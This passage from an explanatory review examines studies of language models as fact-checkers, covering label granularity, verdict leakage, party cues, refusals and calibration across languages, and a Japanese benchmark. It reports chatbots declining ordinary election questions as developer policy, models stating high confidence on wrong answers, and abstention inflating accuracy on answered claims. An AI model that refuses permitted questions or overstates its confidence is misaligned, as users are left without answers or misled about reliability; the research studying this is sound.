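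Actual results show a smaller rise in accuracy from using two labels instead of six. DeVerna and colleagues report that Hoes, Altay and Bermeo (2023) found GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims with two labels. With all six, its accuracy ranged from 10% on True claims to 47% on Mostly True ones. GPT-4o's score of 0.26 on six labels therefore does not mean that it misjudged the basic truth of three quarters of the claims.

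For *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) needed to rate millions of social media posts automatically. They first checked their method on 2,159 PolitiFact claims from September 2022 to July 2024, none of them rated Half True. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, without web search, scored each claim from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). The table shows the average score for each PolitiFact rating.

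| | True | Mostly True | Mostly False | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Both models put the four ratings in the right order on average, but GPT-5.4 mini gave even True claims a fairly high score. The team chose a cut-off for each model to turn the scores into two labels. GPT-5.4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.725, recognising 90.8% of the false and mostly false claims and 65.7% of the true and mostly true ones. GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.698 and recognised only 52.2% of the true and mostly true claims.

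GPT-5.4's result is less impressive than it may look. About 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, so calling everything false would have been right more often than GPT-5.4, whose accuracy works out at 88%. That strategy would have had a much lower macro-F1, however, at 0.48. When GPT-5.4 put a claim in the true group, it was right only 42% of the time. The team also set the cut-offs using the same claims they tested on, which tends to inflate the scores, and they left out Half True claims, the ones nearest the border between true and false. However, they asked only for a number, so the test does not show how well GPT-5.4 would do if told to reason at length.

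Professional fact-checkers also disagree with each other, which limits how high any model's agreement with them can go. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied more than 1.6 million fact-check requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. According to figures from this research cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), three hired professionals who rated 188 posts agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time. Given this level of disagreement, a score close to 100% on finely graded labels would suggest that a model had seen the ratings.

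### What the summaries supplied

DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise each PolitiFact article in a paragraph and added the rating at the end, in the form "(PolitiFact verdict: Mostly False)". For each claim, a search program picked the three, six or nine most similar summaries from a database of 24,451 and put them in the prompt. When it picked six, the summary for the claim itself was among them 98% of the time.

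Stanford reports that the best set-up reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, up from 0.27. In the paper's full results, these are o3-mini's scores, but o1 (0.91) and GPT-4o Search (0.92) did slightly better with summaries.

The average improvement of 233% comes from 35 comparisons, in which each standard model counts three times, once for each number of summaries. These percentages depend heavily on the starting score. Llama 3.2 11B had the largest gain, 351%, but reached a macro-F1 of only 0.66, while GPT-4o Search gained 21% and finished with the highest score. With six summaries, macro-F1 rose by about 0.53 on average across all set-ups, which is still a very large gain.

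DeVerna and colleagues conclude from this that the key limitation is "not how models reason over information" but whether they have the right information. The experiment cannot establish that, because the prompt nearly always contained the answer. A model only had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy its last few words. Reasoning could add little to such a task, which is consistent with o1 and GPT-4o scoring within 0.01 of each other.

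The result shows that most of these models can match a claim to an existing fact-check and repeat its rating, which is useful for claims that recur. Even this takes some ability, since Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.38 when given the ratings. But the result provides little evidence about claims that nobody has checked yet, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that performance on breaking news may be worse.

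### The same articles without the verdict

A better test would give the models the facts from an article and leave out its conclusion. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) came close in *Recon, Answer, Verify*. They took 2,982 PolitiFact claims, merged Pants on Fire into False to leave five labels, and paid annotators to delete the ruling from each article, along with any sentence that revealed it. In an article about a photograph said to show a car crash in Eminence, Indiana, for example, the annotators removed the remark that "this photo doesn't show it". The deletions shortened the articles by about 18%.

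The team then tested Llama 3.1 70B with a direct prompt and with their own system, in which the model writes simple questions about the claim, answers them one at a time and then picks a label. They also ran this system without any article, so the model had to answer its questions from parametric knowledge. The table gives macro-F1.

| | Verdict removed | Full article |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.32 | 0.57 |
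| Question by question | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Question by question, no article | 0.26 | 0.22 |

With the direct prompt, removing the giveaway sentences reduced the model's score by almost half, so much of its apparent success with the full articles came from reading the fact-checker's opinion. The last row gives an idea of the noise. Both columns use the same claims with no article, so the difference of 0.04 should come from chance.

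These results suggest that reasoning and access to information both matter. Giving the question-by-question system an article with the verdict removed raised its score from 0.26 to 0.42. With the same article, working question by question instead of answering directly raised the score from 0.32 to 0.42. Access to information alone is unlikely to explain this second gain, since both approaches used the same article.

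Removing the opinions from the articles may also have removed some facts, which would make the model look worse at using evidence than it is. Still, three annotators who labelled 200 of the claims agreed fairly well with each other and with PolitiFact (Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People could evidently recover most of the ratings, while Llama's best score was 0.42.

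Shukla and colleagues also ran their system without evidence on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, for which human annotators had written 1,287 questions that a fact-checker would need to answer. The system answered 42% of them correctly from its training alone, which supports the case for better access to evidence. But the questions it generated itself covered only 37.6% of the human ones, as judged by a language model. Search would not fully make up for this, because a system that does not generate the right question will not search for the answer.

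### The speaker's party

DeVerna and colleagues named the speaker in every prompt, so the models may have judged claims partly by who made them. The researchers did not test the same claims with the names removed or exchanged. Comparing the models' ratings with PolitiFact's would not show whether the names had an effect, because any bias the models shared with PolitiFact would count as agreement.

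The researchers measured the political leaning of the sources that OpenAI's search models cited. Most were sites that Democrats share on Twitter more often than Republicans do, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact itself. Nearly 99% of the citations went to sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers generally credible. A site's audience is weak evidence about the accuracy of its articles, and the measurement does not show that the models' verdicts leaned the same way.

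*@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary users showed the same pattern in earlier research. Because the two groups of accounts posted different content, the gap could reflect a difference in accuracy, a bias shared by all the raters, or both.

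Separating these explanations requires changing the political cue while keeping the facts the same. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) did this by replacing neutral terms in German claims with flattering or disparaging ones that suit one political side, then asking six models whether each version was true. The use of judgemental words affected the verdicts more than which side the words favoured, though a few models showed some political bias. Telling the models to be objective did not remove this bias.

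Changing the named source can also greatly affect other kinds of judgement. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had models label political statements as positive, negative or neutral, and found that naming a party changed the labels. In an earlier version of the experiment with people, only the names of extreme parties had this effect, but the names of centre-left and centre-right parties also changed the models' labels. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025) in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China".

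Neither experiment had models judge whether a factual claim was true. A model might reasonably use the speaker's identity to work out what an ambiguous statement means, but the speaker's party has no bearing on whether a stated unemployment rate is correct. A direct test would give models identical factual claims under Democratic and Republican names and compare the verdicts, but none of these studies did that.

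## Refusals and stated confidence

DeVerna and colleagues counted every "not enough information" answer as an error. Other studies exclude these answers from the accuracy score, so a model's rank can depend as much on how often it gives them as on its factual knowledge.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 text claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. The claims up to 2020 came from X-Fact, an older multilingual collection, and the later ones from ClaimReview entries. There are 23,215 claims in English and 118 in Khmer, the language with the fewest.

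The models could not use search. The prompt asked for "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if the model could not decide, and allowed no explanation. The team merged the fact-checkers' ratings into two labels, counting "partly false" and "misleading" as false.

The first two columns of the table give the paper's rates in percent. GPT-4o's two rates add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures must cover only the claims a model answered. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

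| | No verdict | Accuracy when answering | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6 | 54.6 | 40.6 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7 | 53.4 | 33.8 | 29.5 |

(The paper's introduction gives Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 62.73%, and its results section gives 63.82%.)

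GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the claims it answered and the fewest wrong verdicts, but the much weaker GPT-3.5 gave a correct verdict on far more claims. GPT-4o's accuracy of 73.3% is just below the 75% above which fully confident answers score better than "don't know" on Rothermel and colleagues' squared-error scale.

Saju and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50%. That baseline is probably too low, because fact-checkers mostly examine false claims, so a model that always answered "false" would score well above 50%.

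### How declining raises accuracy

Suppose a test has 60 easy claims and 40 hard ones. Model C answers everything and gets 54 of the easy claims and 20 of the hard ones right. Model D gets 51 of the easy claims right and declines all the hard ones.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| Model D | 60 | 51 | 9 | 85% |

D looks 11 points more accurate than C on answered claims, although C did better on the easy claims and no worse than chance on the hard ones. Accuracy over all 100 claims puts C ahead by 74% to 51%, but does not show that C gave almost three times as many wrong verdicts. A reader needs both the accuracy on answered claims and the share of claims answered to work out how often a model is right, is wrong or declines to answer.

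The same thing happens in the six sample claims that Saju and colleagues print. GPT-4o answered only one, a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory, and correctly called it false. GPT-3.5 answered five and got two right. Counting only the claims each model answered, GPT-4o's accuracy is 100% and GPT-3.5's is 40%, but GPT-3.5 gave twice as many correct verdicts.

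All five models declined one of the six items, an Italian one that translates as "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". They were right to decline because it reads like an article headline and makes no claim. Some refusals in the full dataset may therefore reflect faulty items rather than gaps in knowledge.

Researchers call this general problem selective prediction. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies it to fact-checking and describes a trade-off between answering more examples and making fewer mistakes on those answered.

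### Facts and opinions

The title of the paper by Saju and colleagues refers to a gap in models' accuracy between factual claims and opinions. GPT-3.5 labelled a claim as factual if its wording asserted a fact, or as opinion if it expressed a personal belief or interpretation. About 40% of the claims were labelled factual, and all five models were less accurate on these. The table shows accuracy in percent.

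| | Factual claims | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0 | 57.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2 | 60.9 |

The models were weaker on factual claims, but their share of "no verdict" answers did not differ consistently between the two kinds of claim.

Saju and colleagues suggest that models rely on tone, formality and plausibility, which help with opinions but not with a specific figure or event. One of their examples is a true Serbian statement that agricultural exports in early 2011 were 40% higher than a year before. The wording doesn't indicate whether the statement is true, so a model has to guess unless it has learned the export figures. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama called it false, GPT-4o and the larger Llama gave no verdict, and Mixtral called it true.

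The labels are open to doubt, however. The team checked 50 and accepted 48, but GPT-3.5 labelled the sample claim about HIV in the coronavirus an opinion, though it is a widely debunked false statement of fact. If many conspiracy theories were labelled as opinions, the opinion group would be easier for reasons unrelated to opinion.

For GPT-3.5, the team also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The odds of a correct verdict were 2.7 times as high for opinions as for factual claims. For example, if GPT-3.5 was right on 60% of a group of factual claims, the regression would predict about 80% for otherwise similar opinions. The regression included the language and the fact-checkers' rating, so differences in these are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could not account for how famous a falsehood was.

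Errors also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and the environment and on 21.9% of those about health and pandemics. The odds of a correct verdict were half as high for claims rated partly true or misleading as for those rated false. This is partly because the labels were merged, which left no suitable answer for a model that detected the true part of a half-true claim.

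### Refusals after the training cutoff

A well-calibrated model should decline to judge claims from after its training cutoff more often than earlier ones. Saju and colleagues tested this with 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025. GPT-4o's "no verdict" rate rose from 43.0% on the main dataset to 51.6% on these claims, and GPT-3.5's rose from 16.6% to 34.7%. The open models' rates changed less.

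Yet GPT-4o's accuracy on the claims it answered did not fall. In the main dataset, it scored 72.6% on claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% on later ones. In the newer set, it scored 83.5% on claims about events after its cutoff, but it answered only 917 of those 1,970 claims, so it got about 39% of the total right. Other models were less accurate on the newer claims about events after their cutoffs than on the post-cutoff claims in the main dataset. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.6%, and the smaller Llama 3.1's fell from 68.6% to 57.6%.

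GPT-4o's score of 83.5% is surprisingly high for events it should not have known about, even though it covers only the claims the model answered. Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added newer data in later training, or that the models judged claims by their wording and plausibility. A tendency to answer "false" would also raise the score if most of the recent claims were false.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) supports that last explanation. It tested models on 1,056 true and 1,056 false claims from after October 2023, the latest cutoff among the models. Accuracy on answered claims was lower than for claims from before September 2021, although the models' general pattern stayed similar. Smaller models also answered fewer of the new claims.

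### Decisive small models and hesitant large ones

The main test by Qazi and colleagues has 5,000 claims in 47 languages. Between them, 174 fact-checking organisations had rated the claims plainly true or false, and about 59% are false. The nine models, released in 2023 and 2024, answered without search.

Eight of the models received each claim with three everyday questions in the claim's language: "Is this true?", "Is this false?" and "Is this true or false?" All nine received a long English prompt that cast the model as a professional fact-checker and told it to answer true or false only "when absolutely certain". Two annotators sorted the free-text replies into true, false and other. Hedged replies, such as "likely true", counted as other.

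The table gives the percentage of claims on which each model gave a definite verdict, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| | "Is this true?" | Fact-checker prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67 | 88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52 | 69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 38 |
| o1-preview | not tested | 72 |

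With the fact-checker prompt, GPT-4o was right on 89% of the claims it answered, or about 34% of all claims, and wrong on about 4% of all claims. Llama 2 7B was right on around 60% of the claims it answered, an accuracy it could have matched by calling every claim false. It was right on about 53% of all claims and wrong on about 35%.

Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves while skilled people underrate themselves. They warn that organisations with little money will use the small models, which are cheap and decisive but often wrong. Checking 1,000 claims cost less than 10 cents with Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B and $2.22 with GPT-4o.

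The comparison with human self-assessment is loose because Qazi and colleagues measured confidence by the share of definite verdicts and never asked the models how sure they were. Under their rules, "there is no evidence for this" counted as a verdict of false, while "I'm not aware of any credible reports of this" counted as no verdict. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how their developers trained them to phrase answers.

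Refusal rates also depended heavily on the prompt, so they are not a fixed trait of a model. Mistral 7B gave a definite verdict on 45% of claims when asked "Is this true?" and on 98% when told to answer only if certain. It was less decisive than its larger relative Mixtral with the simple question but far more decisive with the fact-checker prompt.

Larger models are not always more accurate either. In the test by Saju and colleagues, the larger Llama 3.1 declined more often than the smaller one, as the Dunning–Kruger comparison would predict, but it was also nine percentage points less accurate when it answered. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, gave verdicts on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those. That made it right on about 61% of all claims, more than GPT-4o or Llama 2 7B, and wrong on about 12%. It cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, 40 times as much as GPT-4o.

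A third measure in this study, "abstention-friendly accuracy", counts every undecided answer as a success, so it shows how rarely a model gives a wrong verdict. GPT-4o scores about 96% on it with the fact-checker prompt, but a model that declined to judge any claim would score 100%.

### Differences between languages

In the study by Qazi and colleagues, language had a much larger effect on whether the models answered than on whether their answers were right. The next table gives the percentage of claims that received a definite verdict, averaged over the three everyday questions.

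| | English | Portuguese | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 41 | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79 | 82 | 68 | 45 |
| All eight models | 67 | 58 | 46 | 30 |

Accuracy on answered claims was significantly lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, but by no more than 4.3%. Someone asking in Hindi would get fewer than half as many correct verdicts as someone asking in English, mostly because the models gave no verdict more often in Hindi. Reporting only accuracy on answered claims would leave out most of this disadvantage.

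Claims in different languages also differ in subject. To examine the effect of subject, the team drew 1,000 claims about richer countries (the "Global North") and 1,000 about poorer ones (the "Global South"), each set balanced between true and false. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 509 of the Global North claims and 224 of the less familiar Global South claims. Its accuracy on the claims it answered was 3.9% lower for the Global South, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller Llama 2 7B answered 958 and 872, and its accuracy was significantly lower for the Global South.

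Quelle and Bovet found that the model did much better on non-English claims when they translated the claims into English first. Since translation doesn't change a claim's subject, some of the disadvantage must come from the language itself, and a user could reduce it by asking in English.

For GPT-3.5, Saju and colleagues found much larger differences in accuracy between languages. Its error rate was 49.9% on Serbian claims, 46% on Arabic and 41.9% on Polish, but 17.1% on German and 12.5% on Dutch. The amount of text in each language cannot fully explain these differences, since Polish and Dutch have similar shares of the text online. Fact-checkers in different countries also choose different kinds of claims, which may contribute. When the team grouped claims by several features at once, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 67.6% of factual claims about the economy or environment in Serbian from before 2019,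 but on only 5.2% of opinions about health in German from after 2019. With two labels, the first rate is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model favoured one verdict on claims where the other was usually correct.

Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, in *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, also found significant disparities for three open models across X-Fact's 25 languages. Saju and colleagues built their dataset on X-Fact, so the two studies share many claims and are not independent evidence about which languages are hardest.

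### Refusals as company policy

A chatbot may also decline to answer because its developer wants it to avoid a subject. Researchers put 100 election questions to three chatbots in the two weeks before the British general election of July 2024. According to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Google's Gemini often refrained. Such a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly.

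Such policies can change quickly. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's tests, the share of chatbot responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Most of the chatbots declined many questions about news and politics in 2024, but in 2025 they answered every prompt. They had also gained web search, so this was not a closed-book test, but refusals affect the score in the same way.

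If the chatbots had declined 30% of the prompts in 2024, false responses would have made up about 26% of the answers they gave. Roughly half of the reported increase would then have come from answering more prompts, and the other half from a real decline in reliability. The whole increase matters to the public, because people received almost twice as many false answers to the same number of questions.

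### Confidence in percentages

A percentage could be more useful than a refusal, because users could choose how sure a model must be before they rely on it. However, GPT-4V's confident errors on pictures show that a model can express high confidence when it is wrong. Two separate properties determine whether stated percentages are useful.

Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model states 90% confidence on 100 claims and gets 70 right, and states 60% on another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 10 points.

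The other property is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model that states the same confidence for every answer scores 0.5, even if it is well calibrated.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) compares models' stated confidence on fact-checked claims with a score based on their internal certainty and the consistency of their reasoning. The score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence on three datasets, for both open and commercial models. The researchers who ran the comparison also invented the score, so they had a reason to favor it. But Qazi and colleagues also distrusted stated percentages and therefore counted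 definite verdicts instead.

The second property can fail on hard material, as results from biomedical questions show. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent models without search on 200 questions from each dataset, asking for answers and confidence. The table compares one of the two standard datasets with MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions.

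| | Accuracy, standard (%) | AUROC, standard | Accuracy, specialist (%) | AUROC, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5 | 0.87 | 57.5 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0 | 0.84 | 45.0 | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0 | 0.82 | 31.0 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0 | 0.54 | 41.0 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0 | 0.46 | 30.5 | 0.49 |

On the specialist questions, four of the five models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user who trusted only the confident answers would have gained little on these questions, where errors were most common. The AUROC values for the standard dataset are rough because each model made only 8 to 26 errors on it.

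Size did not predict how well a model stated its confidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model at 1.6 trillion parameters, had the lowest AUROC on the specialist questions. Qwen3.7-Plus, with about a quarter as many parameters, had the highest AUROC on both datasets in the table.

Models from different developers can also misjudge their confidence in opposite directions. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a test in which models guessed who had written a text and stated how confident they were. Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, stating 43% confidence on average but being right 5% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all its answers, compared with 5.1% for the DeepSeek model.

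Medical and authorship questions are not very similar to news claims. For example, a model may have learned to be cautious about naming the author of an anonymous text without being equally cautious about rumours. Fact-checkers therefore cannot apply the figures from these studies to news claims, but the results are a reason to measure a model's stated confidence on such claims before using it, separately for easy and hard claims. None of these studies compares stated percentages across languages.

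### Full Fact's tests of chatbots

In 2026, Full Fact began testing how chatbots handle questions from the public. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its team asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team manually scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

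Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several models also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Models were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Full Fact gave credit for citing good sources and for up-to-date information, so its scores reflect the whole service, including any search, rather than closed-book verification. The "confidence problem" in the report's subtitle refers to answers that don't signal uncertainty, for example about whether a policy has changed. This differs from poor calibration, in which stated percentages don't match accuracy.

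In August 2026, Full Fact published tests of models on fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the subjects. The later errors would be unsurprising in a model without search, since it had no access to the new articles, but a model with search would have had to fail to find or use a published correction.

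### What verdicts do to readers

Qazi and colleagues' abstention-friendly measure treats undecided answers as harmless. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan, Yang and Menczer, 2024) gives reason to doubt that. In its experiment, more than 2,000 Americans judged political headlines, and a randomly chosen group of them saw fact-checks written by an early version of ChatGPT.

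ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was "unsure". Some readers who would otherwise have dismissed a headline may have taken "unsure" to mean that it had a fair chance of being true.

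Other participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines, but not true ones, and were more willing to share both kinds. Because the choice was theirs, some of this difference may reflect who asks for a fact-check, or which headlines they were already inclined to believe.

Models often leave false claims undecided. In the main test by Qazi and colleagues, they left more false claims than true ones undecided. The team rules out data imbalance as the cause, but 59% of the claims were false, which would produce some difference by itself.

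*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a later set of randomised trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. Some participants researched political issues by talking to a chatbot, and others searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe true information more and misinformation less, to the same extent.

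The two findings are compatible. The British trials measured the average effect of whole conversations, so the benefit of many good answers could have outweighed the harm from a few bad ones. The American experiment had separate results for the headlines that the model got wrong or could not settle. It also used an early chatbot and short written verdicts, so the size of the effect could differ for a current model that gives reasons for its uncertainty.

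## Claims taken from chatbots' own answers

People made most of the claims in the tests so far, but chatbots' answers also contain statements that need checking. A checking model cannot recall a published verdict on a sentence that a chatbot has just written, because none exists, although it may recall a fact-check of the rumour behind it. However, models learn from much the same text, so the same falsehood may cause errors in both the answer and the check.

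Models can catch some of their own errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) designed questions on which models often gave a wrong answer and then invented facts to justify it. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This rate could be much lower for errors that come from a lack of knowledge.

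### Answers to questions about Japanese rumours

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. The questions come from JSocialFact, a collection built from X posts and their Community Notes. The right answer to about 75% of JSocialFact's 385 questions is "no", according to *ソーシャルメディアからの偽・誤情報データセットとLLM正確性ベンチマークの提案* (Nakazato, Onishi and colleagues, 2025). One question is whether men are immune to HPV, a sexually transmitted virus.

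Niwa and colleagues picked 85 questions at random and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Japanese models. Another model split the answers into single statements and filled in missing names and dates, so that each statement made sense on its own.

Three professional annotators then judged every claim against up to ten web pages. The pages came from a list of approved sites, mainly those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations. The team excluded two fact-checking sites. The annotators labelled each claim supported, refuted or NEI as of the date the team collected the pages, such as 15 February 2026. The scores leave out 175 claims that cannot be true or false, such as opinions. The remaining 1,738 claims comprise 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 NEI.

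About 79% of the claims that the annotators could settle are true, even though most of the rumours are false. The chatbots presumably denied many of the rumours and added accurate background. In fact-checkers' archives, by contrast, most claims are false, so a model that leans towards "false" loses little accuracy.

The labels have some weaknesses. When only one of the three annotators found evidence, the label based on that evidence usually stood, so some labels rest on one person's reading. Two more people relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But these two people received the passage used in the original judgement, so this check could not show whether the original annotators had missed a page. The team also left out PDF files, a common format for government documents. If a model had learned a fact from a PDF, the benchmark could count its correct verdict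 as an error because the annotators had nothing to confirm it with.

Under the guidelines, annotators were to label a claim that something had not happened as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event. Yet the dataset's page, *JSFactCheckBench Dataset Terms of Use*, lists 48 such claims as NEI. They make up about 3% of the scored claims, so they cannot change the results much.

### Scores with and without evidence

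Niwa and colleagues tested four open models adapted to Japanese, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and two commercial models. In the closed-book test, they prompted each model to give a label without an explanation, and to choose NEI if its own knowledge was insufficient. They repeated the test with the reference date added, then with the original question and the chatbot's full answer as well. They also ran versions that supplied the passage the annotators had relied on. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

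| | No evidence: claim only | No evidence: claim and date | No evidence: claim, date, question and answer | Passage: claim only | Passage: claim, date, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.418 | 0.265 | 0.691 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.437 | 0.327 | 0.695 | 0.352 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.474 | 0.307 | 0.752 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.256 | 0.724 | 0.334 |
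| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.770 | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.753 | 0.750 |

Choosing among the three labels at random would score 0.313, and always answering "supported" would score 0.23. Given only the claim, all six models scored above both baselines, but even Sonnet 5 reached only 0.600.

Giving the models the deciding passage raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.27 and halved the gap between the best and worst models, from 0.16 to 0.08. Much of the closed-book gap therefore seems to come from differences in what the models know, rather than in how well they compare a claim with a text.

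Some models had more trouble finding the passage than reading it. When the team supplied extracts from up to ten pages, one of which contained the passage, Sonnet 5 scored 0.705 on the bare claims, while Llama-3.1-Swallow scored 0.458, hardly better than with no evidence.

The closed-book scores do not measure only knowledge, because almost a third of the claims are NEI. One example of an NEI claim in the annotators' guidelines is that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. A model that has no information about when he was born gets full credit for answering NEI.

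### The ambulance fee

One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A chatbot answered that it normally incurs a fee, and correctly gave the number as 119. The annotators labelled the claim "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" as refuted, because a page they consulted stated that users currently pay nothing.

Judging the bare claim without evidence requires knowledge of how Japan pays for its ambulances. A model that had learned mostly about American ambulance bills might wrongly accept the claim. If the prompt also includes the chatbot's answer, the false statement appears twice, once in the answer and once as the claim, alongside a correct telephone number. The repetition is not evidence, because the claim is a sentence from the answer and would match it whether true or false. The prompt included a warning to the models not to "treat agreement with the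 answer as evidence".

The open models mostly failed to follow that warning. Their closed-book scores fell to between 0.256 and 0.327, and three of the four did worse than random guessing. A model that accepted every claim would score 0.23, which is close to these results. This fits the strong bias towards "supported" that Niwa and colleagues found in the predictions.

The bias persisted when the models had the deciding passage. With the passage alone, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of the claims "supported", almost exactly the true share. Adding the question and the chatbot's answer raised this to 93%. About 47% of the claims were refuted or NEI, so the model must have wrongly accepted at least 85% of those. In the ambulance example, a model with this bias could be given a passage saying the service is free and still label the claim that it costs money "supported". All four open models scored lower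 with both the passage and the chatbot's answer than with neither.

The commercial models' scores changed much less than the open models' scores. Without evidence, the question and answer lowered them by at most 0.013. When the models had the passage, the drop was about 0.06 for GPT-5.1 and about 0.01 for Sonnet 5. The commercial models differ from the open ones in both size and training, so this comparison can't show which difference explains the smaller changes.

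### Why surrounding text has this effect

Niwa and colleagues suggest that the open models treat the chatbot's answer as evidence for the claim. That is plausible, but the experiment had no control in which the surrounding answer contradicted the claim or was about something else.

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy, with and without an unrelated passage about everyday activities. The passages made all five models more likely to accept the false claims. Acceptance rose 14 points more for false claims than for matching true ones, though the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims, which left little room for a rise. Part of the fall on JSFactCheckBench may therefore come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever the text contains.

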